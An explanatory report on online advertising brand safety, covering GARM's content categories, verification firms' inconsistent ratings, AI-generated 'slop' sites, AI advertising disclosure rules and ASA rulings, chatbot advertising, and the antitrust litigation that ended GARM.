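Platforms apply the definitions through their own policies. When someone uploads a video to YouTube, Google's AI models analyse the pictures, sound, comments and other data to decide whether the video may carry advertisements. Human raters check many of the videos, and their decisions become training data for the models. Advertisers can then choose stricter settings. On Meta's platforms, according to Rijo, the middle setting excludes GARM's high-risk content, and the strictest also excludes medium-risk content.

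On ordinary websites, verification firms such as DoubleVerify and IAS rate pages for safety. Buying software uses these ratings to filter out pages before bidding, and the firms also check where advertisements appeared afterwards. A page that a firm has never crawled has no rating, so an advertiser must choose whether to avoid all unrated pages. The standard message announcing an auction has no field for a safety rating, so each firm sends its ratings to the buying software through its own connection.

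Different parts of the industry pay for these checks:

| Check | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policy | The platform's software and raters | The platform |
| Pre-bid filter and post-bid check | Verification firms | Advertisers, and publishers that use the tools |
| Media Rating Council audit | Accounting firms such as EY and Deloitte | An industry-funded council |
| Brand safety certificate | Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) | An industry membership body |

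These arrangements affect which mistakes get attention. A platform earns more when more of its videos can carry ads. A verification firm's main customers are advertisers, who notice an ad in an embarrassing place sooner than they notice a news article their ads were wrongly kept off. A publisher that loses money from a wrong rating may not be a customer of the firm that issued it.

### Audits, certificates and the word "safety"

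The Media Rating Council dates from the early days of American television and checks whether audience measurements are reliable. Digiday's *How GARM and MRC work together on platform brand safety* explains that platforms themselves supplied the figures in GARM's first report on harmful content, with no independent check. GARM wanted the Council to audit such figures, but most platforms were reluctant to open their data and technology to outsiders.

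YouTube did accept an audit of its controls, including what Google calls its advertiser safety error rate:

error rate = impressions beside unsafe content / all impressions

An impression is one showing of an advertisement. Google takes a random sample of 1,000 impressions a day, five days a week, and has raters judge the video that accompanied each one. It averages the results over 60 days of sampling, or 60,000 impressions. Google reports that less than 1% of impressions accompany videos that are unsafe under the GARM floor, with a margin of error between 5% and 10% of that rate.

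If the samples are independent, that margin of at most 10% implies that the unpublished rate is at least about 0.6%. At 0.6%, an advertiser that bought 10 million typical impressions could expect about 60,000 of them to appear beside content that no advertiser is supposed to fund. The rate doesn't count videos that YouTube wrongly barred from advertising, because they have no impressions to sample.

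Many services sold as "brand safety" did not check images. *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Council's response. The Council's 2012 guidelines cover checks based on keywords and other text, often applied to a whole website, and don't mention safety. A 2018 supplement covers individual pages and videos, including their images and sound. According to the trade site PPC Land, the supplement also requires human review, regular updates, and separate data for training and testing a classifier.

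Few firms had built services to the 2018 standard, and fewer had been accredited. In October 2025 the Council ruled that accredited firms could no longer describe a text-based check as brand safety, and gave them six months to comply. An accredited firm that offers such a check must tell customers that the check does not cover images, video or audio. The firm must also disclose its error rates, how often it crawls pages, and when it applies a whole website's rating to a page it has not classified.

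Accreditation at the level of individual content is still mostly limited to big platforms. The Media Rating Council (2025) accredited Meta's controls for the Facebook and Instagram feeds. The Media Rating Council (2026) accredited labels that the firm Zefr gives to English-language YouTube videos, though not to Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. In its list of decisions for April to June 2026, the Media Rating Council (2026) extended Google's own accreditation to Shorts. It also continued DoubleVerify's accreditation for checks on whole sites and apps, while the list's entry for IAS's main measurement systems excluded ad verification.

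TAG offers a separate certificate, and more than 110 companies held one when the programme began in September 2020. A certificate covers only what its underlying standard covers. An opinion article in AdExchanger complains that TAG renewed its certification of the social network X in June 2024 although X's safety controls didn't cover replies. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, defended the decision by citing GARM's standards.

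### News articles that lose advertising

Keyword blocking works much like the C4 blocklist and makes the same kind of error. A list that contains "breast" can keep advertisements off an article about breast cancer research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, advertisers blocked so many related terms that they also avoided educational articles about the disease.

In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues cite an estimate that American news publishers lost $2.8 billion in 2019 because of excessive keyword blocking. Their digital advertising revenue that year was $12 billion. The estimate comes from a report by CHEQ, which sells advertising technology, and predates the wide use of AI classifiers.

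To see whether newer tools did better, Smith and colleagues collected ratings from three large firms for 3,219 articles on 51 news sites. They took the ratings from the code of the sites, which pass them to Google's advertising server.

| Firm | Safety categories | Articles rated | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 22.2% |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | 35.5% |
| IAS | 29 | 1,666 | 53.7% |

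Forty-four percent of the articles were rated unsafe by at least one firm. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on specialist ones, such as business publications. These figures don't show how often advertisers avoided the articles. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if it triggered any IAS category, including politics and pop culture. Many of these ratings were therefore closer to suitability warnings than to judgements that no advertiser should appear beside the article.

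The disagreements between firms are harder to explain away. When two firms rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha allows for chance agreement because two firms that each called 80% of articles safe at random would still agree 68% of the time. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers normally want at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The three pairs of firms scored 0.53, 0.42 and 0.19.

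Differences in the lists of categories explain only part of this. Smith and colleagues also compared categories that two or more firms shared. When at least one firm had flagged an article, the firms disagreed in 63% of cases, and in 87% for hate speech. IAS was also inconsistent between two of its own categories, "Adult" and "Sexual Content". Of the 179 articles it flagged under either, it rated 155 unsafe in one and safe in the other.

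The researchers had no set of correct answers, so they could not calculate each firm's accuracy, but some mistakes were obvious. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs. Oracle flagged a New Yorker article on Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on exploding pagers in Lebanon for death or injury, although the article reported nine deaths and 2,750 injuries. An advertiser can choose one firm and learn how it rates content, but a publisher has to deal with whichever firms its advertisers use.

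One of the researchers works at DeepSee, a company that classifies websites for advertisers and so has a commercial interest in the call for better ratings. The team has published its data so that others can check it.

### Advertisements beside harmful material

The evidence of unsafe placements consists mostly of examples. *“AI” brand safety technology*, by the advertising research firm Adalytics, describes brands' advertisements on harmful pages, although some of the brands were paying for pre-bid filters, post-bid checks and keyword lists. The investigation began when a multinational company asked for a review of its placements. Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*, apparently referring to the same research, notes that the brands belonged to the WFA and had bought from accredited firms.

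Adalytics's observations show that a brand can pay for several layers of protection and still fund material below the floor, though Adalytics states that they don't show how common the problem is or what caused it. In the most serious case, advertisements appeared on a website that hosted child sexual abuse material, according to a January 2025 Adalytics report cited in a letter from the office of US Senator Blackburn.

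YouTube's error rate is consistent with Adalytics' examples. When companies buy billions of impressions, a filter that is right more than 99% of the time can still let many ads appear beside unsuitable content. But YouTube's figure covers only one platform, which controls all its own videos. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the open web, the websites outside the big platforms.

### Mass-produced AI pages

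In an analysis by TAG (2026), the Association of National Advertisers in the US and the technology firm Fiducia, "AI slop" received the top grade more than 70% of the time. The grade was based on technical measures of advertising quality rather than filters for harmful content, although a caption in Rijo's *Explaining brand safety* states that brand safety filters gave it.

The analysis defines AI slop as low-value, mass-produced content that is mostly AI-generated, exists to earn advertising money and has little human input, originality or value to readers. The use of AI is not enough by itself. Automated sports results don't count, and neither do articles that an editor has improved with AI's help. The study compared slop with "clean" advertising space:

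| Measure | AI slop | Clean space |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic, such as visits by bots | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Advertisements that were viewable | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Price per thousand verified impressions | $7.08 | $6.15 |
| Sites built from a common template | 30.0% | 1.2% |

PPC Land explains that the owners design these sites to load quickly, display measurable advertisements and avoid the bot traffic that fraud filters look for. The pages score well because the tests measure how an advertisement is delivered, not whether the article is worth reading. TAG attributes the higher price to the good scores, which is plausible, but the comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

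Harm filters also miss the same pages, because all 12 GARM categories describe harmful content and a worthless page may contain none. Common subjects on the slop sites were recipes, hairstyles, travel and parenting. A dull, inaccurate recipe for banana bread contains no violence, hate or nudity. Even the invented viral stories on some sites may fall outside the misinformation category, because the floor covers only falsehoods directly connected to harm. The advertiser still pays for the attention of readers who got nothing from the page and may think less of the brand advertised on it.

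TAG and its partners estimate that slop receives between 1.3% and 2.4% of automated ad spending on the open web. The lower figure comes from the firm Mobian, which examined individual pages across $14.84 million of spending, with people checking the flags. Its 99% confidence interval is 0.98% to 1.56%. DeepSee produced the higher figure by classifying whole websites across $33.97 million of spending.

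TAG calls the results consistent, but 2.4% is well above the top of the page-level interval, so sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Labeling a whole website as slop also counts any worthwhile pages on it as slop, and people may not have checked those labels. The lower figure therefore looks better supported for the spending it covers. Both figures are averages, and individual advertisers spent anywhere from 0.11% to 13.84% of their budgets on slop. Established publishers had almost no slop.

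Existing tools can remove much of the slop. About 88% of it was on sites also classed as "made for advertising", which crowd pages with advertisements and buy cheap visitors, and many advertisers already exclude those sites. The other 12% passes current checks and costs more per verified impression than clean ad space. In May 2026 IAS released a filter for low-quality AI pages that works before and after bidding. IAS, which sells the filter, reports a 24% lower cost per successful result on other pages. At its release, the filter covered only English text on the open web.

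The problem may be bigger on social media. One firm told the analysts that 25% to 40% of social video space was "misaligned", and that slop was a large and growing part of that. This is the firm's own estimate of a vague category, and the study did not measure it.

### Which definitions companies use now

GARM closed in August 2024 after X sued its parent body, but its framework remained in use. *Retooling Brand Safety in a Post-GARM World* (Meier, 2024) reports that YouTube had not changed its policies and that Pinterest still used the floor and risk tiers. Vanessa Otero, who runs the news-rating company Ad Fontes Media, told Meier that no rival set of categories had replaced GARM's, even if companies mentioned it less. In late 2025, Google still used the GARM floor in explaining its error rate.

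Smith and colleagues, by contrast, describe an industry without a common standard. Both accounts are partly right, because companies share GARM's vocabulary, but each platform translates it into its own policies, and each verification firm has its own categories and secret classifier. The Media Rating Council decides which accredited services may use the term "brand safety", but its guidelines do not define which content is safe. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft of the council's first AI standards, which concern the use of AI in measurement, is due in early 2027.

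No organisation has taken over updating GARM's definitions. TAG's description of AI slop, for example, is not officially part of the 12 categories. Smith and colleagues want a new standard with concrete examples for each risk level, a public set of pages labelled by people, and a way for publishers to appeal. They suggest advertisers and publishers could force verification firms to adopt it by jointly demanding it. Companies have reason to hesitate, because X's lawsuit accused GARM's members of acting together to withhold advertising, and in April 2026 the US competition regulator, the FTC (2026), took action over alleged collusion between the largest advertising agencies.

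## Advertising rules for AI-generated content and AI assistants

The brand safety floor covers the material around an advertisement, and the industry has separate rules for advertisements made with AI. In a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade association with more than 700 members, 83% of advertising executives reported using AI in creative work. US trade bodies have mostly worked on when advertisers should tell the public that they used AI. The British self-regulator instead checks whether the finished advertisement breaks the rules that apply to all advertisements.

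### When an advertisement needs a label

The IAB published its voluntary AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework in January 2026. When it released a second version on 18 August, the IAB (2026) argued for labelling only some uses of AI, because people who see labels everywhere learn to ignore them.

An advertisement needs a label if its use of AI creates a material risk of misleading a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or made by a person, regardless of how much AI went into producing it. Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, lists the three criteria behind this test: whether people could mistake the content's origin, whether AI affects how the advertisement presents the product, and whether the result goes beyond what people expect from ordinary advertising production.

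The IAB (2026) illustrated the test with examples in the first version, including these:

| Content | Label required | No label required |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Furniture and rooms that both come from a prompt | A real photograph of a supplement bottle in an AI-generated kitchen |
| Video | A whole advertisement generated from a prompt | A filmed stunt with the safety rigging removed by AI |
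| Voices | A dead celebrity endorsing a watch, even with the estate's approval | A generic AI voice explaining a product |
| People | A photorealistic AI influencer | An animated gecko |

A chatbot in an advertisement also needs a label if people could take it for a human. Text generally doesn't need a label, since the law already forbids false claims no matter who or what wrote them.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. An advertisement doesn't need a label if an authorised clone of a racing champion's voice endorses a car, but it does if the clone narrates a race he really won as though he had recorded the words at the track that day.

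The framework allows a hotel to use AI to remove tourists from footage of its property without labeling the edit, because editors could always do this with older tools. This is hard to reconcile with the test, since someone choosing a hotel may well care how crowded it is. The framework makes an exception for edits that could mislead people, but doesn't apply it here.

Marketing Dive reports that the second version kept the earlier recommendations, but some details changed. The first version recommended text labels and allowed an icon only where text would seriously weaken the advertisement. US advertisers can now use either text or a sparkle icon, which is less informative to people who don't know what it means. The new version is stricter about advertisements that software assembles for each viewer from existing parts, because the whole advertisement now needs a label if any part does.

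### Who decides and who checks

The organisation that creates the advertisement is responsible, and a brand may share that responsibility with its agency. Within 60 days, a company should appoint an AI Disclosure Lead. It should also train its creative, production, media and communications teams, add a four-question checklist before launch, and include labelling in its normal legal review. Software can record which AI tools staff used, but a person has to decide whether the advertisement needs a label.

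The company then records its decision in the file's metadata using C2PA, an open standard for documenting how someone made and edited a file. One field shows whether the use of AI met the threshold for a label, and another shows whether the advertiser applied one. A platform can reject a file if the first field is "met" and the second is "no". But if an advertiser wrongly enters "not met", the two fields are consistent, so the platform has no reason to reject the file.

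EMARKETER's *IAB’s AI disclosure framework* notes that the first version of the framework had no audits or penalties, so it works only where agencies choose to adopt it. The second version has no enforcement powers either.

Some laws do carry penalties, and they take precedence over the framework. According to Rijo, EU rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require advertisers to label an authorised clone of a celebrity's voice even in an ordinary endorsement, a use the IAB exempts. The same campaign may therefore need a label in the EU but not elsewhere.

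### The study behind the 31.5% figure

The IAB bases its case against labelling everything partly on a study by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, of New York University and Emory University. They compared advertisements made by human experts, expert designs modified by AI, and advertisements made entirely by AI. The abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment and a field study.

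For the field study, the researchers ran a campaign for beauty products on Google's display network, which places banner advertisements on websites and apps. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, by a company that sells AI advertising software, puts the total at 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks across ten creative conditions. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click:

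| Advertisement | Click-through rate | Clicks per million impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Made by human experts, no label | 3.73% | 37,300 |
| Made entirely by AI, no label | 4.44% | 44,400 |
| Made or modified by AI, with a label | 2.56% | 25,600 |

As The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains, the 31.5% fall compares labelled AI advertisements with unlabelled human ones:

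(3.73 − 2.56) / 3.73 = 31%

The published figure doesn't compare AI advertisements with and without a label, so it may understate the label's effect. Measured against unlabelled advertisements made entirely by AI, the fall would be (4.44 − 2.56) / 4.44 = 42%. This estimate is rough because the 2.56% also covers AI-modified advertisements, which did no better than human ones even without a label.

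The result also comes from a single campaign. In a shampoo advertisement, the pictured hair is a kind of evidence that the product works, so people may mind AI more there than in an advertisement for insurance. The field figures measure clicks, not purchases.

If the effect holds more widely, an advertiser that labels its AI-generated pictures loses clicks to a competitor that doesn't. It would even do better to go back to human designers, if they didn't cost too much more. It could also photograph the product and generate only the background, which the IAB exempts. The study found no significant gain in clicks from modifying human designs with AI, so the main benefit would be lower production costs.

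Larger studies suggest a further incentive. *AI in Disguise* analysed more than 16 billion impressions on a display advertising platform and found that AI-generated images attracted more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not look like AI. A later version, with a different sample of more than 500 million impressions, found that AI advertisements roughly matched human ones in click-through rate, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*. If the earlier result is right, advertisers gain most from the AI-generated images that viewers are least able to recognise, which are also the images where a label would be most informative.

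The IAB also cites a survey in which 73% of Gen Z and millennial consumers said that disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference. The combined figure doesn't show how many people a label would attract, and clicks are better evidence of how people respond than their own predictions.

The IAB is also concerned about the implied-truth effect, in which people find unlabelled content more believable because other content is labelled. This is at least as much a problem for the IAB's own approach, because if only some AI-made advertisements have labels, the exempt ones may look more authentic than they are.

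### The international code and the British regulator

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a global business organisation, publishes an advertising code that many national self-regulators use as a model. The code requires advertising to be legal, decent, honest and truthful, and its 2024 edition also covers advertisements made with AI. The IAB borrowed the code's definition of advertising and reports that the ICC, too, cautions against blanket AI labels. The ICC leaves enforcement to national bodies.

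The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides complaints under the CAP Code, the national rules for non-broadcast advertising. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the ASA's guidance on AI-generated content and deepfakes, the existing rules apply in full however an advertisement was made. The advertiser is liable if an AI tool produces a harmful stereotype, according to Mondaq's *ASA warns on AI-generated content and deepfakes*.

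An AI label doesn't excuse an advertisement that breaks another rule. On 25 May 2025 the gambling company Midnite posted on X an AI-generated video of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech to his Liverpool teammates. According to the ASA ruling, the video carried the words "ai-generated parody", and Midnite added in a reply that all voices and likenesses were fictional. Two people complained, including a researcher from the University of Bristol.

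Gambling advertisements in the UK must not feature a person or character likely to appeal strongly to under-18s. The ASA decided that Alexander-Arnold, a star footballer who had played for England, had such appeal. It found breaches of three gambling rules, according to Wiggin's *Your ‘editorial’ content may well be an ‘advert’*. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights September 2025* (2025) explains that using AI was no defence, because the rule covers characters as well as people.

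In September 2026 the ASA banned a Midnite TikTok advertisement whose AI-generated character looked under 25. Tupikova (2026), in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*, reports that the marketing affiliate behind it argued that the man was not real and so had no age. The ASA cited his "casual and youthful presentation". Judging by appearance makes sense, since an invented young man can attract young viewers as easily as a real one.

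The regulator often doesn't need to establish whether an image is AI-generated. On 25 March 2026 it upheld 22 complaints about an advertisement for a robotic toy dog, according to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the footage appeared to show real or AI-generated puppies instead of the toy. Either would have misled buyers about the product, and the company had no adequate evidence that the toy was that lifelike.

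The ASA can rule only on advertisements. Scottish Legal News' *UK watchdog bans AI advert which ‘objectified and sexualised’ women* covers an advertisement for PixVideo, an AI video app, that gave the impression that users could create nude images with it. The company replied that the app could not remove women's clothing from images without their consent. The ASA could ban the advertisement for giving that impression, but finding out what the app can do would require testing its model and filters.

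The ASA tells advertisers to withdraw or change an advertisement, but it cannot fine them. It publishes its rulings, as well as lists of non-compliant advertisers and influencers and of cases it has referred to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. It can also ask media companies to refuse an advertiser's business. Bad publicity may deter a large brand, but it matters less to a small app developer that can return under another name. A short social media campaign may also be over before the ASA publishes its ruling.

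### Certificates, contracts and a new US framework

MediaPost's *Will Responsible AI Be Deja Vu All Over Again* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Association of National Advertisers confirmed it had met privately with the IAB and the American Association of Advertising Agencies to begin an "AI Responsibility" framework. The article includes a comparison with the industry's earlier problems with advertising fraud and brand safety. The three bodies were only starting work, so companies had no criteria to meet yet.

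Media companies can seek Ethical AI Certification from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a North American organisation best known for auditing newspaper and magazine circulation. AAM describes the certification as a way to prioritise transparency, accountability and ethical practice when adopting AI. On 29 October 2026, its British counterpart, ABC UK, announced a partnership with AAM on certification in *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

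Both bodies describe the certificate as covering an organisation's practices. A publisher could presumably earn one by telling readers how it uses AI and having editors review the output. The certificate would be useful to an advertiser, but it would not show what data the publisher's image generator was trained on, which only the developer knows.

Some brands bar online creators from using AI in campaign content. Peterson (2026), in *Why brands are writing no-AI clauses into creator deals*, quotes Kurt Stadelman of the marketing firm Pearpop, who sees more and more contracts with this restriction. Stadelman says creators welcome the clauses because they fear that AI-generated content will crowd them out of people's feeds.

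The disputes are about which uses of AI the contract clauses cover. Pearpop has had to specify several times that creators may still use AI in the background, for example to develop a script or analyse how past videos performed. The clauses have more force than the IAB's framework because a brand can sue over a broken contract. But a ban on all AI use would be hard to enforce, because a script that a creator drafted with a chatbot and then read aloud is much harder to detect than a generated clip.

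### "Commercially safe" image generators

These rules and contracts apply to people who make or publish advertisements. Advertisers could affect AI models more directly as customers, by paying for models trained on particular kinds of data.

Adobe's image generator Firefly is the best-known example of commercial demand affecting what goes into a model. Adobe markets it as "commercially safe" because it trained the model on licensed pictures, including those in its Adobe Stock library, and on works whose copyright has expired. This appeals to advertisers because a generated picture that resembles a protected character could lead to a lawsuit. Their demand gives Adobe a reason to pay for pictures and check them.

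Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them with the rival generator Midjourney. Contributors had submitted these images to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that it moderates every submission, including AI-generated images, to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and similar material.

Moderators can see whether a picture contains a logo, but not which works its generator was trained on. Midjourney was trained on images from across the web, so a contributor's licence to Adobe doesn't show whether the original artists agreed to the use of their work. The report weakens the claim that all of Firefly's training material was properly sourced, though it doesn't show that Firefly's pictures infringe copyright.

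"Commercially safe" is also mainly a claim about legal risk. A moderated stock library probably contains far less pornography and gore than a web crawl, which should make unsafe output less likely. But even the most strictly filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues trained produced some unsafe pictures. Stock libraries also hold many lawful pictures of children, so a model might still combine lawful images into illegal ones. A licence gives permission to use a picture but doesn't prevent this.

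### Advertisements inside a conversation

Advertising inside AI assistants gives advertisers another possible way to influence output, because the model writes the content that the advertisement accompanies. In the most intrusive design, the advertisement is part of the answer. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a research prototype that inserted product placements into a chatbot's replies. In a test on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, 433 of the replies contained the product. A "Sponsored" link beneath such replies opened an explanation of why the user was seeing the advertisement.

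In January 2026, OpenAI announced a different design for advertisements that it would test in ChatGPT in the US. It said labelled advertisements would appear below the answer and would not influence it. Its rules for the test excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom its software predicted to be under 18, and barred advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The next month, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Both companies set these policies themselves and can change them.

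Excluding health conversations from advertising resembles the way brands avoid sensitive news articles to protect their reputations, but the ban on advertisements near mental health conversations also protects users who may be easy to exploit. Verification firms can crawl a public web page before an ad auction. A conversation is private and doesn't exist until the user starts typing, so the developer has to classify it, and loses revenue whenever its classifier excludes one.

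Britain's ordinary advertising code covers advertisements within AI-based environments, according to Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025*. The code should therefore cover a paid product placement in a chatbot's answer, although users can complain only if they realise that someone paid for it.

So far, little suggests that advertisers will demand changes to the models themselves. In a survey by the verification firm IAS and the polling firm YouGov, cited by EMARKETER, 61% of US digital media professionals said they were excited to advertise within AI-generated content, and only 2% rejected the idea outright. If an advertiser objects to certain conversations, the developer can stop showing advertisements there, which is much cheaper than filtering the training data and retraining the model.

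## Joint advertising standards and competition law

Many of the advertisers that shared GARM's definitions compete with one another, as Mars and Nestlé do in chocolate. Agreements between competitors can violate US competition law even when they have nothing to do with prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. One kind is a group boycott, in which several companies agree not to do business with another company.

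A company acting alone can generally stop advertising on a website for any reason. Ten companies can leave in the same week without breaking the law if each decided independently. If they agreed to leave together, a court has to decide whether the agreement harmed competition. A shared standard makes it harder to tell whether there was an agreement, because companies that apply the same standard will often avoid the same pages without discussing them.

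### The House report and the end of GARM

In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *GARM's Harm*. According to MediaPost's *In GARM's Way*, the staff concluded that GARM had probably broken antitrust law by organising companies to avoid outlets with "disfavored" content. They also accused it of colluding to cut advertising revenue to X, formerly Twitter. A staff report has no legal force. The committee's Democratic staff replied in *Delusion of Collusion* that the chairman's investigation was itself undermining companies' independent decisions about where to advertise.

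X sued the WFA and several advertisers in a federal court in Texas on 6 August 2024. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, just after Elon Musk bought it, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. X claimed billions of dollars in losses.

Webster's *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (2024) reports that, two days after the suit, GARM announced it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case. The World Federation of Advertisers' *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026) dates the closure to 9 August. No court had yet considered whether GARM had done anything wrong.

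### X's lawsuit

The case was unusual. As The Texas Lawbook points out, a typical antitrust claim alleges that competitors conspired against their customers, but here a company that sells advertising space was suing the companies that buy it.

Some defendants made deals with X. X dropped the consumer goods company Unilever from the lawsuit in October 2024, and Unilever said that X had committed to meeting its responsibility standards. X added the video platform Twitch in November and agreed the following April to release it if Twitch met undisclosed conditions, according to The Star's *Musk’s X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025).

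The other defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. X argued in July 2025 that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to act together (MLex, *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims*, 2025). The defendants answered that no "GARM Rules" existed, let alone any that called for a boycott (MediaPost, *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*).

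Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026 without deciding whether the advertisers had conspired. Even if they had, she ruled, X had not shown an "antitrust injury", meaning the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. She compared X's allegations with two kinds of boycott from earlier cases:

- **A boycott on behalf of a rival.** In one earlier case, a large hospital allegedly wanted a competitor shut out so that it could charge higher prices. X had not alleged that Pinterest, or any other social media company, was behind the advertisers' decision.
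- **A boycott by middlemen.** In another, retailers stood between the boycotted sellers and the public. GARM did not buy advertising space to resell, and its members did not try to stop anyone else from advertising on X. In Boyle's words, they "merely decided that they would not buy from X".

Boyle dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, which means that X cannot bring them again unless a higher court reverses the decision. She dismissed the claims against the Danish energy company Ørsted and some brands' foreign entities because her court lacked jurisdiction over them, so X could bring those claims in another court. She had earlier dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* notes that she did not rule on the merits of that case, so the decision does not indicate whether such a boycott is lawful.

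The WFA then settled with X on 29 July 2026, although it had won in court four months earlier. It promised not to "form or restart GARM or a similar initiative". A WFA spokesperson declined to comment when asked for the terms of the settlement, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. The promise prevents the WFA, which had brought the world's advertisers and platforms together on standards, from doing so again. Other trade bodies can still write standards, and three US associations began a joint framework on responsible AI that October.

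A week after the settlement, X asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to revive its claims against ten advertisers. X called their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", as quoted in Ars Technica's *X wants to keep suing advertisers* (2026). The US Department of Justice sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). In November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands urged the court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal is still pending.

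The appeal is largely about what counts as antitrust injury. The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting neither side, argues that Boyle merged the question of whether the boycott harmed competition with the separate question of whether X's losses came from the part of the boycott that would make it illegal. The institute says a court should answer the second question by assuming that the boycott was illegal. X would then meet the test easily, because lost advertising revenue is exactly what a boycott by buyers would cause. The institute takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition, so X could win on antitrust injury and still lose the case.

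The economist and law professor John Yun supports X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026). He argues that a boycott need not involve the victim's competitors, and that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls on that partner. He cites three Supreme Court decisions, including one against dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to patients' insurers. If the Fifth Circuit accepts this reading, a seller of advertising space could sue its buyers without showing that a rival platform was involved.

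### What the Omnicom order forbids

While X was suing the advertisers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the agencies that buy advertising space for them. Omnicom wanted to acquire The Interpublic Group for $13.5 billion, which would combine the third- and fourth-largest media-buying agencies in the US into what the FTC expected to be the largest in the world. The commission alleged that agencies had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain websites and apps, partly through industry associations. It approved the merger in September 2025 on conditions that last ten years.

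The conditions concern decisions made on certain grounds, which the final order calls "Covered Bases". PPC Land lists them as political or ideological viewpoints, adherence to journalistic standards set by outside parties, and commitments to diversity, equity or inclusion. The restrictions work as follows:

| Conduct | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a third party to steer clients' spending on these grounds | Barred |
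| Refusing or setting conditions on placements on these grounds | Barred, unless a client directs it |
| Keeping lists of publishers to avoid or favour, or ranking publishers, on these grounds | Barred, unless a client directs it |
| Following one client's own express instructions | Allowed |
| Avoiding fraudulent content | Allowed |

The FTC's proposed order, published in June 2025, also barred Omnicom from offering one client's exclusion list to another. Without that ban, an agency could have turned one advertiser's choice into a common list for all its clients. The final version refers to the client's "express and individualized direction" (FTC, 2025), so each client has to give its own instructions.

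The final wording also covers viewpoints about the "veracity of news reporting", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, which matters for the misinformation category in GARM's framework. Omnicom apparently can't on its own keep all its clients' ads off sites that a rating firm considers unreliable, but a client can ask it to do so for that client's ads. The listed grounds don't include nudity, gore or pirated films, so a general policy against those still seems lawful.

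The order is a settlement that binds only Omnicom, and no court tested the allegations behind it. But in April 2026 the FTC, joined by a coalition of states, took action against the largest agencies. According to MediaPost's *FTC* (2026), on 30 June Havas became the last of the six big agency groups to settle, on undisclosed terms. Agencies therefore face tighter limits than Boyle's ruling alone would suggest.

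### The collusion argument and the replies

Critics of GARM have made many accusations, but the legal argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. GARM's members together had market power as buyers of advertising.
2. The shared brand safety floor worked as an agreement about what none of them would fund.
3. The agreement withheld revenue from lawful speech.
4. GARM's members therefore restrained trade unlawfully.

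X alleged that the advertisers had collective monopsony power, meaning that sellers had too few other customers to refuse the advertisers' terms. The brands reply that X lost customers to competitors after Musk took over. Whether the advertisers had this power depends on how much of the spending open to X they controlled and whether other advertisers could have replaced it, not on how many companies left. The combined budgets of a federation's members also overstate its power if the members decide separately how to spend them.

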